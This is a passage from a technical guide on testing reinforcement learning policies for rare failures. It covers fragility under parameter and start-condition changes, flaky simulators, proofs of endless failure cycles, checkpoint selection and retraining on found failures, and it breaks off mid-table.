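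The left-tail probability can't be used as a failure rate. A policy with a left-tail probability of 10% fails after 10% of updates, but not necessarily in 10% of its episodes. In Rahn and colleagues' set-up, the unchanged policy gets the same return in each of 1,000 runs. Its mean and minimum are equal, so the joint rule discards it however fragile it is. The rule only works when there is variation in the returns of an unchanged policy. Flageat and colleagues call a policy's ability to keep this variation small "policy reproducibility".

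Comparing a successful and a failing variant of the same policy can still help someone study failures, because the variants have almost identical parameters and start from the same state.

### Does a fragile policy also fail in new situations?

A policy that fails after a tiny change to its parameters might also fail after a tiny change to its start condition. In both cases, the robot may be moving in a way that leaves little room for error. If so, a high left-tail probability would at least show which policies to test for longer.

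Rahn and colleagues repeated their measurements from other states that three TD3 runs had visited in training. Updates still caused sharp drops in return, so the problem wasn't specific to the usual starting state. But these measurements also involved changing the policies' parameters, so they didn't test whether the fragile policies failed more often with their parameters fixed.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the starting state of fixed policies instead. They rotated the torso of a simulated walker by up to 0.0005 degrees. The runs visibly diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably, even though the policy and simulator were deterministic.

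They measured this sensitivity with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference grows:

λ = (1/t) × ln(difference after t steps / initial difference),

for a very small initial difference and a large t. If λ is positive, the difference grows exponentially until it is about as large as the range of possible states. If λ is negative, it shrinks away. Young and Pugeault applied the same idea to the rewards of policies from three algorithms on seven tasks. The exponent was negative on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, and positive on the four walking, standing and running tasks.

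On tasks of the second kind, a failure may disappear when the tester changes the start condition by less than any real sensor could detect. This could partly explain why Lin and colleagues found isolated failures surrounded by successes. A replay therefore needs the start condition at full precision, because rounding it to even three decimal places could make the failure disappear.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mathematical link between the two kinds of change. Suppose a policy keeps the same expected return for every parameter change up to size E. Their result is that it also keeps this return for changes to its actions up to some size Δ, where

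Δ ≤ ‖J‖ × E + a term of order E².

Here J describes how strongly the parameters affect the policy's average action. As stated, the formula gives an upper limit on Δ, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy can tolerate action changes of any particular size. Lee and Yoon give only an informal argument about changes in the simulated physics.

In one example, an agent has to reach a goal past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. With ordinary PPO, the agent learns to take the shortest route through the gap, where a slightly wrong action causes a collision. With an added method that favours parameters with stable returns, it learns to stay farther from the obstacles.

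The link is therefore plausible, but left-tail probability should not be the only criterion for selecting policies. Measuring it with 1,000 updates takes 1,000 episodes per policy, which the tester could instead use to run the unchanged policy from 1,000 different start conditions.

### Training for a narrower spread

The same problem arises when trying to make policies less fragile during training. Rahn and colleagues tried a method that estimates, for each proposed update, the conditional value at risk of the returns that would follow a further update. It rejects the proposed update if this value gets too much worse. The method lowered the left-tail probability of existing policies within 40 training steps, but it requires many extra episodes.

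In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a way to avoid those episodes. PPO includes a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. They replaced its single prediction with a distribution of possible returns, and penalised states where this distribution was lopsided (measured by skewness) or had heavy tails (measured by kurtosis).

The table gives the standard deviation of returns after one further update, averaged over ten training runs. Lower values mean that updates changed the policy's performance less.

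| Task | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalty on kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Hopper and Walker2D, with average returns similar to those of ordinary PPO. On HalfCheetah it increased the spread by more than half.

Jabs and colleagues suggest that the method helps when the critic doesn't track the variation in actual returns. The correlation between the two was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO did best, and only 0.20 on Walker2D. These results fit the explanation, but four tasks are too few to confirm it. Ant and Hopper had almost the same correlation, 0.49 and 0.50, yet the penalty reduced the spread by 27% on one and 75% on the other.

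The standard deviation is also a poor measure of rare failures. A policy that returns 3,000 after 99% of updates and 0 after the other 1% has a standard deviation of about 300. Another policy whose returns vary evenly around 3,000 can have the same standard deviation and almost never drop below 2,000. *Moments Matter* is therefore good evidence that training can make a policy's performance steadier from one update to the next, but not that it removes rare failures from a fixed policy.

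### Simulators and physical machines

Most of this evidence comes from simulated benchmark tasks, which is one objection to it. The simulated racetracks are generated by placing 12 points at random, unlike tracks designed by engineers, and the two agents' failure rates depend on how often this produces a difficult bend. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between simulated and real conditions could make people overconfident in a system.

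The objection is strong against the specific numbers, because we can't infer from a failure rate of 1 in 40,000 on random tracks how often the same agent would crash on a real road. It is much weaker against the general point that policies with equal averages can have different failure rates. One pair of learned policies is enough to establish that this can happen, and nobody designed the racing agents to demonstrate it. But we can't tell from simulated examples how common or how large such differences are on physical machines.

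Tests on a physical cart-pole provide limited evidence. Policies 105 and 134 from Lange and colleagues both did well in the short test, but only policy 105 dropped the pole in the longer ones. Its settling times varied so widely that in at least one run the pole must have taken more than 100 seconds to stay up for good.

This happened on standard industrial hardware with real delays and sensor noise, so it wasn't a quirk of a simulator. But Policy 105 failed often, and five runs per policy are too few to detect failures that occur once in thousands of episodes. Running 2 million episodes on a physical machine to look for them would take 463 days without a break, even at 20 seconds each.

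Engineers therefore do much of this work in simulation for road vehicles too. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving systems, discusses a method that also moves through levels from ordinary traffic to rare, dangerous situations. Practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but that the many variables in a traffic scenario are a key limitation. Their experience suggests the approach is useful outside benchmark tasks, although it doesn't show how much failure rates differ between real driving policies with the same average.

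## Checking that a low return is the policy's fault

A very low return, even one that the tester can reproduce, isn't always the policy's fault. The start condition may have been too hard for any policy, or chance events may have made an ordinary start unusually hard. The simulator may have malfunctioned or given the policy wrong information about its surroundings. The reward function may have given a low score to an episode in which nothing bad happened. The tester can usually tell these explanations apart by checking the record and then rerunning the episode with one thing changed.

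| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly designed reward | Watch the recorded episode and apply the failure test | Nothing went wrong in the task |
| Wrong observations | Compare the policy's inputs with the simulator's true state | Inputs are late, missing or in the wrong order |
| Unstable simulator | Replay with the same seed | The outcome changes |
| Bad luck | Keep the start and draw new chance events | The policy rarely fails again |
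| Impossible start | Run other good policies from the same start | All of them fail |
| Simulation error | Shorten the time step or use another simulator | The failure disappears |

The checks on reward and observations can be done without running new episodes. Wrong observations are easy to overlook because the policy still runs and just seems bad at its task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several such faults with a test for each. For example, if a policy reacts too late, the tester should log how old each sensor reading was when it arrived. If a policy starts failing after a programmer reorganises the code, the inputs may have changed order.

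### Replaying with the same seed

A replay with the same policy, start condition and seed should end the same way. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, measured how often repeated runs end differently. They cut the routes of a standard driving benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran a driving network with fixed parameters through each one ten times in the CARLA simulator. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of collisions or other violations differed between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the results never differed.

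In one scenario, a software bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier, which is plainly the simulator's fault. Another scenario, in which the car met an oncoming car at a four-way stop, is harder to judge. Its reruns ended in a safe crossing, a deadlock, a collision or several collisions. Small differences in timing also occur on real roads, so a driving system that sometimes crashes at this junction probably has a fault, even though the simulator's instability exposed it.

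Besides the rounding differences, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists communication delays and the timing of the controller's calculations as possible causes. Updating the simulator can have the same effect. Farama, which maintains a widely used collection of reinforcement learning tasks, warns that the MuJoCo physics simulator behaves slightly differently between versions because the order of its arithmetic changes.

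If replays give different results, the tester should run more of them and record how often the policy fails, because a single successful replay doesn't rule out a fault in the policy.

### Drawing new chance events

Suppose the delivery robot policy P2 collided in an episode where a person stepped out from behind a pillar. The tester reruns the episode 100 times with the same layout and robot starting position, drawing new movements for the person each time. If P2 collides in one of these reruns, the original collision required unusually bad luck. If it collides in 30, the layout is dangerous for P2. The original episode, like the selection episodes, doesn't count towards the total.

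A low return after bad luck is still the policy's fault if other policies handle the same bad luck better, so the tester should run a second policy through the same 100 variations. If P1 collides in two of them and P2 in 30, P2 is at fault. If both collide in about 30, the situation may be hard for any robot, or the two policies may share a weakness.

If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, the tester should vary the policy's random draws separately from the environment's. A collision that depends only on which action the policy drew is still the policy's fault.

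### Trying other policies from the same start

Automatic checks can rule out nonsensical start conditions, but not ones that make the task impossible. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) is a set of 8,000 test cases for robot policies in which something changes during the task, such as an obstacle appearing. Software checks that each scene is stable, visible and within the robot's workspace. These checks don't show that a robot could complete the task, and a human audit of whether it could was unfinished.

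The easiest way to show that a start condition is possible is to find a policy that succeeds from it. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a filter called Multi-Policy Test Case Selection. It runs m different policies from each candidate start, with the same random seed, and calculates

difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m, or 0 if they all fail.

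With 15 policies, a start from which 14 fail scores 14/15, the highest possible score. A start from which all 15 fail scores 0, because no policy has shown that it can be solved. The filter also groups the starts by how differently the policies behave when they begin there and how confident the policies are in their actions, and keeps only the hardest start in each group.

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games and chose strong ones for the experiments. They generated candidate starts with a genetic algorithm and with MDPFuzz, one of the fuzzing methods described earlier. The middle columns give the share of candidate starts from which at least one policy succeeded. The last column gives the average failure rate of 20 other policies on solvable starts that MDPFuzz found by making one policy fail.

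| Game | Solvable, genetic algorithm | Solvable, MDPFuzz | Failure rate of other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | about 90% | 74% | 42% |
| Breakout | 73% | 63% | 24% |
| Seaquest | 80% | 89% | 50% |
| Space Invaders | 49% | 38% | 88% |

More than half of the Space Invaders candidates may therefore have been impossible, so blaming the policy for every failure could have been wrong most of the time. The last column helps separate faults of one policy from faults that many share. The other policies handled about three quarters of the Breakout starts, so those failures were mostly specific to the policy being tested. In Space Invaders, nearly every policy had the same trouble.

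Choosing starts by the difficulty score raised the failure rate of the 20 other policies by 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game and the source of candidates. Adding policies to the filter made the chosen starts harder, but each extra policy had a smaller effect than the one before.

The filter is imperfect evidence of whether a particular failure was the policy's fault. Betten and colleagues counted an episode as a failure only if it ended within ten steps, so a policy could pass and still have no way to survive the eleventh. They also fixed the random events, so a policy may have passed through luck. Rerunning the policy from the same start with new random seeds would show whether it can pass reliably.

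A start from which every policy fails may still be solvable. If each of 15 policies has an independent 20% chance of succeeding, all of them fail 3.5% of the time. Policies trained in the same way often share weaknesses, which makes it more likely that a solvable start will be wrongly judged impossible. It is therefore most useful to test policies from different algorithms or, even better, a hand-designed controller.

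A tester who has no other policy for comparison can train one, which *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the challenger. The challenger learns only from recorded episodes of the policy under test, so training it takes much less time than training the original. The tester then runs both policies from the same starting state. If the challenger earns a higher return, the tested policy could have done better. The method assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

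On five tasks, the best type of challenger exposed an average of 2,518 such cases per task. But He and colleagues counted any difference in return, so a car that reached the hilltop one step late could count as a case. To show that a severe failure was avoidable, the challenger should not fail by the same test. When a challenger does no better than the tested policy, He and colleagues also take this as a sign that the policy is close to optimal. This is weak evidence, because the challenger learned from the tested policy's behaviour and may make the same mistakes.

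Another approach needs no second policy. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a policy has a bug if it solves a problem but fails an easier version of it. If the delivery robot reaches its goal in a crowded room and then hits a wall when the tester removes one chair, the failure was avoidable, because the first route would still have worked. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether a result changes as it should when the input changes. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, note that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be correct.

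### Changing the simulator

A failure that occurs in several independent simulators is unlikely to come from an error in one of them. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three driving simulators to test three lane-keeping networks that had learned from recorded driving rather than rewards. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures occurred in all three. When they searched in two simulators at once and favoured roads on which the results agreed, the average rose to 70%.

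Sorokin and colleagues reasonably treat a failure in all three simulators as a true defect. Other failures are harder to interpret because these networks steer from camera images, and each simulator draws the road differently. If a car leaves the lane in only one simulator, the cause may be a simulation error or a fault in the network, which may cope badly with unfamiliar images.

Changing the time step is simpler than setting up another simulator. A simulator calculates motion in small jumps, and larger jumps are usually less accurate. The rule for each jump is called the integration scheme. For a pendulum with angle θ, angular velocity ω and time step h, the explicit Euler scheme calculates

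θ_new = θ + hω  and  ω_new = ω + h × acceleration.

The semi-implicit Euler scheme updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the angle: θ_new = θ + hω_new. Both schemes approach the same motion as h shrinks.

### Controllers that never settle

Cyranka and colleagues used these changes to study the controllers with the poor worst cases described earlier. They first trained a large neural network by reinforcement learning. They then used an evolutionary search to fit short formulas to its actions, and trained a network with only ten hidden neurons to imitate it. Fitting alone gave a formula with a mean return of −1,061, so they adjusted the numbers in the formulas to improve their returns. They also tested a formula that other researchers had published.

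The team trained their pendulum controllers with the semi-implicit scheme and a step of 0.05 seconds. The table gives mean returns over 100 episodes in that simulator and three altered ones. The last two columns use half the time step, which doubles the number of steps and penalties per episode, so their returns are halved for comparison.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
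|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −138 | −149 | −139 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −156 | −145 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −159 | −497 |
| Formula tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 | −166 | −510 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −216 | −455 |

In the training simulator, the published formula performed as well on average as the large network. Switching to the explicit scheme made the formulas three to five times worse but hardly affected the large network. Halving the time step without changing the scheme made little difference to any controller's average return. Without the adjustment for episode length, halving the step would have doubled every return, and a tester might have blamed the controllers.

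To find the bad trajectories behind these averages, the team used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that samples start conditions, keeps those with the largest total penalty and samples again around them. They looked for trajectories that stay more than a set distance from the upright position for the whole episode.

Over 1,000 steps in the training simulator, the search found returns of −426 for the large network, −874 for the published formula, −927 for the small network, and −9,870 for one of the team's own formulas. With the explicit scheme, the published formula's return fell to −5,391, while the large network's was −401.

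### Proving that a failure lasts forever

A long simulation can't show that a pendulum will never settle. One trajectory, simulated with a smaller step, took 17.8 seconds to come close to rest, longer than the ten seconds of a standard episode. A controller that fails for 1,000 steps might likewise recover later. Rounding errors could also have produced a trajectory that isn't a solution of the exact equations.

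Cyranka and colleagues ruled out rounding errors with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. Every calculation produces another such range. The ranges widen as the simulation goes on, so one proof covering 1,000 steps needed numbers with 163 binary digits.

To prove that a failure lasts forever, they looked for a cycle, since a deterministic system that returns to an earlier state must repeat itself. Let g be one step of the simulator with its controller. A cycle is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, x_m where each state leads to the next, x_k = g(x_{k−1}), and the last leads back to x₀, ignoring whole turns of the pendulum. Subtracting one side of each equation from the other gives a function G that equals zero exactly when the states form a cycle.

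The computer first finds an approximate cycle x̄ and a matrix A that roughly inverts the derivative DG. It then uses interval arithmetic to calculate three bounds:

- Y is at least ‖A G(x̄)‖, which measures how far x̄ is from being an exact cycle.
- Z₀ is at least ‖I − A DG(x̄)‖, which measures the error in the approximate inverse.
- Z₂ is at least ‖A(DG(x) − DG(x̄))‖ for every x within a chosen distance r* of x̄.

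If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*, then a true cycle exists within a distance Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) of x̄. This is because the map x − A G(x) brings any two nearby points closer together, so applying it repeatedly leads to a single fixed point, which is the cycle.

The proofs cover both the training simulators and altered ones:

| Controller | Training simulator | Altered simulators |
|---|---|---|
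| Pendulum, published formula | No cycle proved | Endless rotation with the explicit scheme, and with the semi-implicit scheme at steps of 0.01 s or less |
| Pendulum, formula tuned by evolution | No cycle proved | Endless cycles with the explicit scheme |
| Pendulum, formula tuned by gradient | Endless cycle | Endless cycles at smaller steps with both schemes |
| Cart-pole, formula and small network | No settling within 2,000 steps | No settling within 2,000 steps |
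| Cart-pole, large network | Endless cycle close to balance | Endless cycles with both schemes |

The formula tuned by gradient is therefore the clearest example on the pendulum of a controller with a decent average and a permanent failure in the simulator it trained in, so a change of simulator can't have caused its cycle.

With the published formula and the explicit scheme at a time step of 0.05 seconds, the pendulum rotates forever, once every 28 steps. The rotation also appears at much smaller time steps, where the two schemes increasingly agree. At 0.01 seconds, one rotation takes 1.66 seconds with the explicit scheme and 2.02 with the semi-implicit one. At 0.001 seconds, the times are 1.84 and 1.87. This suggests that an accurately simulated pendulum can also rotate forever and that the coarse training simulator hid the problem.

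However, the controllers in these experiments act once per time step, so a smaller step also makes them act more often. To check only the simulation's accuracy, a tester should keep the controller's timing fixed and simulate the physics between actions in smaller steps. If the failure then disappears, the original simulation was probably at fault.

### The cart-pole results

The second task is a simulated cart-pole swing-up. The reward at each step is the cosine of the pole's angle, so keeping the pole upright for all 500 steps earns 500. The team trained these controllers with the explicit scheme and a time step of 0.01 seconds.

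| Controller | Mean return, explicit (training) | Mean return, semi-implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | 383 | 381 |
| Small network | 333 | 273 |
| Formula | 334 | 220 |

This reward can miss an important failure. In one trajectory with the semi-implicit scheme, the formula kept the pole almost upright while the cart accelerated away. To catch such cases, Cyranka and colleagues searched with a score that also penalizes speed. They ran 2,000 steps and turned off the rule that ends the episode when the cart leaves its track, so these scores can be far lower than any return in the normal task.

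In the training simulator, the search found a trajectory on which the formula scored −29,878 and one on which the large network scored 227 out of a possible 2,000. But with the semi-implicit scheme and half the time step, the large network scored −396,075 on one trajectory.

The large network's proven cycle in the training simulator is much milder. The network still loses points forever, but the pole only wobbles near the upright position, so proving that a failure is permanent doesn't show that it is serious.

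Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more bad trajectories. Their results mostly support this but cover only a few controllers on two tasks. In the training simulator, the published formula's worst return on the pendulum was slightly better than the small network's, so size can't be the whole explanation.

### Finding where an episode went wrong

Once other explanations look unlikely, the tester can start looking for what the policy did wrong by comparing the failed episode with a successful one that began in nearly the same way. Rahn and colleagues found sudden missteps, so it makes sense to look for a short stretch where the two episodes diverge.

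The earliest difference between two episodes may be harmless, though. In tasks where tiny differences grow quickly, any two episodes diverge, including two successful ones. The crash may also come long after the mistake that made it unavoidable.

Restarting a failed episode from different steps can show when the policy became unlikely to succeed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with language-model agents that fix software. They returned each failed run to an earlier step, let the agent continue several times with fresh randomness, and measured how often it succeeded. A large drop in the success rate between two steps marks the damaging action.

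They also asked four language models to read the records and mark the first mistake. They tested 95 of the marked steps, and the agent's chance of success didn't fall at 64 of them. Software repair is very different from steering a robot, but the result suggests that reading the record alone is an unreliable way to find the cause of a failure.

For the delivery robot, the method might show that P2 still succeeds in 98% of restarts from second 14, 35% from second 15 and none from second 17. If the collision happens at second 18, the tester should study what happened between seconds 14 and 15.

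Each restart must restore everything that affects the outcome. For MuJoCo, ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State* advises resetting the random number generators along with the saved physical state. If the policy has a memory, that must be restored too.

If neither the policy nor the simulator involves chance, every restart ends in the same failure. The tester can instead restart from each step of the episode with another good policy in control. The original policy's last chance to avoid the failure came no earlier than the last step from which the other policy avoids it.

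### What the policy responded to

The 2020 paper "Understanding RL Vision" analyzes in detail the failures of an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the agent must dodge enemies and saws to reach a coin. The agent saw one small image at a time, had no memory and failed in about one level in 200.

The agent's network also estimated its chance of reaching the coin. The researchers traced how objects in the image raised or lowered this estimate and went through some failed episodes step by step. They explained three of them:

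- A moving enemy hid a saw while the agent was in the air. By the time the saw reappeared, the agent had moved too far to avoid it.
- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, but this made it step off a box and onto an enemy.
- The platform on which the agent meant to land moved out of view, and the agent didn't travel far enough to reach it.

The first and third failures both happen because the agent has no memory and can't account for what it no longer sees. To test this explanation, one could train a version with memory and run it from the same starting points. The researchers also found that unlucky random actions often contributed, which a tester could check by restarting just before the mistake and sampling new actions.

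A convincing explanation of what a policy responds to can still be wrong, so the researchers tested theirs by editing the network's parameters to make the agent blind to saws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. This is good evidence that they had found a part of the network the agent uses to detect saws. It wasn't the only part, because making the saws themselves invisible raised the failure rate to 32.2%.

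The edit supports the general account of how the agent recognises saws, but it doesn't prove the explanation of any single failure. The researchers also picked the three examples by hand, so they don't show how common each cause is. To test the hidden-saw explanation directly, a tester could restart that episode with the enemy moved slightly aside. If the agent then sees the saw and avoids it, the explanation is probably right.

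## What to do with a selected policy

A selected policy does its task well but has at least one known failure, so nobody should deploy it as it stands. The tester can reject it, retrain it on the failures found, pair it with a fallback controller, or keep it as a test subject.

### Rejecting it for a steadier policy

Someone who rejects a policy still needs another one to deploy. One option is to reverse the selection rule and keep the policy whose worst episode is best. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) builds this rule into a training algorithm called TD7. It extends TD3, which the paper found to be unstable. After any given evaluation late in TD3's training, there was about a 30% chance that one of the next ten would score at least 50% worse. TD7 therefore saves its best policy so far as a checkpoint and evaluates that instead of the latest policy.

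TD3 trains after every step, so the policy can change in the middle of an episode. TD7 keeps it fixed while assessing it:

1. Run the current policy for up to 20 episodes and keep track of its minimum return.
2. If an episode returns no more than the checkpoint's minimum, stop the assessment.
3. If all 20 episodes beat that minimum, save the current policy as the new checkpoint.
4. Train for as many updates as the episodes had steps, then repeat.

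Stopping early never changes the verdict, because later episodes can't raise the minimum, though they could raise a low mean. If the checkpoint's minimum is 900 and the new policy returns 870 in its third episode, its minimum will stay below 900 whatever it returns in the other 17.

After the first 750,000 steps, only policies that complete all 20 episodes become checkpoints, so the rule compares minima from equal numbers of episodes. Before that, each policy gets one episode. Longer assessments at that stage slow learning. With up to 50 episodes from the start, the average return on a running task after 300,000 steps was 6,658, compared with 15,031 for the normal schedule. When TD7 moves to 20 episodes, it multiplies the checkpoint's score by 0.9, because that score came from a single episode that may have been lucky.

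The table gives average returns after 5 million steps, over ten training runs.

| Task | No checkpoints | Highest minimum | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18,328 | 18,165 | 18,137 |
| Hopper | 3,851 | 4,075 | 4,061 |
| Walker2d | 6,519 | 7,397 | 7,347 |
| Ant | 10,388 | 10,133 | 9,866 |
| Humanoid | 9,521 | 10,281 | 9,850 |

Choosing checkpoints by their minimum reward raised the average reward by 6% to 13% on three tasks and lowered it by 1% to 2% on the other two. Choosing by the minimum beat choosing by the mean on all five tasks, but by less than 5%, which is within the uncertainty. When Fujimoto and colleagues also let assessments by the mean stop early, the mean did better on Hopper and Humanoid. These results provide some evidence for keeping checkpoints, but little for choosing them by the minimum.

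These figures also don't show whether the rule reduced rare failures, since they are all averages. Twenty episodes are too few to show this, because a policy that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of completing all twenty without a failure. TD7 also doesn't retest its checkpoint, so a policy that was lucky once can remain the checkpoint for a long time.

Among the six delivery robots, this rule would choose P1, which the joint rule discarded and whose minimum reward was 910. But 100 episodes without a failure are weak evidence that P1 is safe. A tester choosing between finished policies can usually run more episodes than TD7 uses during training, and should compare failure rates.

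### Choosing with fewer tests

Testing every candidate under every condition can take too long, especially if the tests involve people. In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues present RPOSST, a method that picks a few test cases from a larger pool. A test case might be a particular opponent or type of weather.

The tester first runs some existing policies, called tuning policies, on every case. RPOSST then chooses a small set of cases and a weight for each, so that a policy's score on the small test is close to its score on the full one. The error for policy j is

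|Σ ŵᵢAᵢⱼ − Σ wᵢAᵢⱼ|,

where Aᵢⱼ is its result on case i, w contains the weights in the full test, and ŵ contains the weights in the small test.

Suppose two policies have these results on three equally important cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Policy Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Using only case 3 overrates X by 0.1. Weighting cases 1 and 2 equally reduces the largest error to 0.05, and weighting them 55% and 45% reduces it to 0.02.

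RPOSST treats this as a game with many rounds. One player proposes a small test, and an opponent picks the policies and full-test weights for which the test is least accurate. The first player then adjusts it. In their experiments, Morrill and colleagues minimised the average error over the worst 1% of these combinations.

One test of RPOSST used one-on-one races in the video game *Gran Turismo 7*, with 46 possible opponents. When limited to two opponents, RPOSST selected the same pair in 90 of 100 repeats. One was evenly matched with the field, while the other was weaker and helped to separate the worst policies from the rest. Races against these two identified the same three strongest policies as races against all 46.

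This is a large saving, but RPOSST reproduces an average, so a small test can be accurate and still miss a rare failure. When the scoring was changed to count a collision as −1, every method had larger errors and RPOSST lost its clear lead. The accuracy guarantee covers future policies only if their results are mixtures of the tuning policies' results, so it may not cover a policy with a new kind of failure. Including some selected policies among the tuning policies would probably help by making that group more varied.

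### Retraining on the failures

Retraining makes sense if no other policy is good enough or if the failure has a clear cause. The simplest method is to start more training episodes from situations where the policy does badly.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) did this with a car that has to cross a grid without hitting a wall. They stored states from training and regularly tested the policy from them. They then started training more often from states with high regret, where the policy did much worse than the best result seen from similar states. The car reached its goal 74% of the time, compared with 50% for standard training and 65% for another method that restarts from stored states.

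The team also kept starting some episodes from ordinary conditions so that the policy wouldn't lose the ability to handle them. As the policy improved on those starts, the team began more episodes from stored states. Even the best of these policies failed in about a quarter of episodes, so the result is weak evidence about faults that occur once in a thousand episodes.

In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues trained policies on six simple games and driving tasks. Before training, they generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of states for each task. One state in each pair was an easier version of the other, so any solution to the harder one would also solve the easier one. They ran the policy several times from both states. If the policy got a lower return from the easier state every time, they counted that as a bug.

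They repeated the test after every 2% of training and added the bugs to a list of start conditions. A state that failed in several tests appeared several times, which made it more likely to come up. The probability of starting an episode from the list was

α × (1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in return between successive episodes, as a fraction of the highest return. With α = 0.5, at most half of the episodes started from bugs, and fewer did when training was erratic.

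Eniser and colleagues compared the number of bugs in policies with similar returns:

| Task | Effect of training on bugs |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, Highway | Clearly fewer bugs |
| Go To Object, Dynamic Obstacle | Slightly fewer bugs |
| Intersection, Bipedal | Mixed results |

On Intersection, a driving task, one group of policies with fairly high returns had more bugs than under standard training. The method also produced high-return policies slightly less often, but it always produced some of the best ones, so the loss in average performance seems small.

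It is harder to tell whether new failures replaced the old ones. Repeated testing catches states that become bugs later in training, but only states in the pool. The team also counted the remaining bugs in the same pool that supplied the training states, so a policy could have learned to handle those states while failing just as often elsewhere.

They warn that a policy can overfit when a task has few bugs, so they lowered α to 0.35 on Go To Object. A selected policy carries the same risk, because the tester may have only one or two failures to train it on.

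### Searching for failures during training

Another approach is to search for new failures throughout training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) uses this to teach a simulated ship the international rules for avoiding collisions. When the ship has to give way, it must turn by at least 20 degrees within a set time and get off the collision course.

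The search changes how a second ship moves. It first tries to create an encounter in which the learning ship has to give way, because the rule applies only then. It then tries to reduce the margin by which the learning ship follows the rule until that ship breaks it. The second ship must obey the rules, so that the violation can be attributed to the policy. Each round of training adds 16 of these scenarios to a pool of 1,024 and removes the oldest.

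The team trained policies with three search methods and compared them with policies trained on random scenarios. The table shows the results on 10,000 random scenarios, averaged over ten training runs per method.

| | Random scenarios | Failure search |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Has to give way | 21% | 33–38% |
| Follows the rule when it has to give way | 78% | 89–90% |
| Breaks a rule, out of all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |

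When a ship had to give way, training with the search roughly halved the chance that it would break the rule. But those ships also had to give way more often, so the overall share of scenarios with a violation fell by only 14–21%. With ten training runs per method, a difference this small could partly be due to chance.

Meanwhile, the ships made larger evasive turns, and the share that reached their goal fell by more than a third, to less than half. Training reduced one kind of failure but made another much more common. Some of this may be avoidable, because Müller and colleagues trained with the search using settings they had tuned for random scenarios.

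They also tested the policies on 10,000 scenarios found by the searches. Ships trained on random scenarios followed the rule in 36% of encounters, and those trained with the search followed it in 72% to 73%. This comparison favours the second group, since the scenarios came from its own training pools. Even the second group broke the rule in more than a quarter of encounters, and the team says that guaranteed compliance would require a separate safeguard.

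Any retrained policy needs a new test. Suppose an engineer retrains P2, which collided in 0.4% of its confirmation episodes. To show with 95% confidence that its collision rate is now below 0.1%, the engineer needs about 3,000 new random episodes without a collision. The engineer should also check that the mean return hasn't dropped, run a new failure search, and rerun the start conditions that caused the old collisions, although passing that last test alone proves very little.

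### Maximising the chance of a good enough return

Changing the training objective may reduce failures without requiring a list of past ones. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) proposes replacing the expected return as the training objective with the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold.

To do this, the agent has to know how much it still needs to earn. If the target is ρ and the next reward is r, the remaining target becomes ρ − r. Let q(s, a, ρ) be the best possible probability of reaching the target after taking action a in state s. Then

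q(s, a, ρ) = E[max q(s′, a′, ρ − r)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. At the end of the episode, q is 1 if the agent has reached the target and 0 if it hasn't. Standard algorithms can learn this by treating the remaining target as part of the state and giving a reward of 1 for success.

This formula is exact when all rewards count equally. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the remaining target should be (ρ − r)/γ. Farhi instead multiplies the probability by γ and leaves the target as ρ − r, which slightly favours reaching the target in fewer steps.

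Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes:

| Route | Return | Mean | Chance of at least 900 | Chance of at least 950 |
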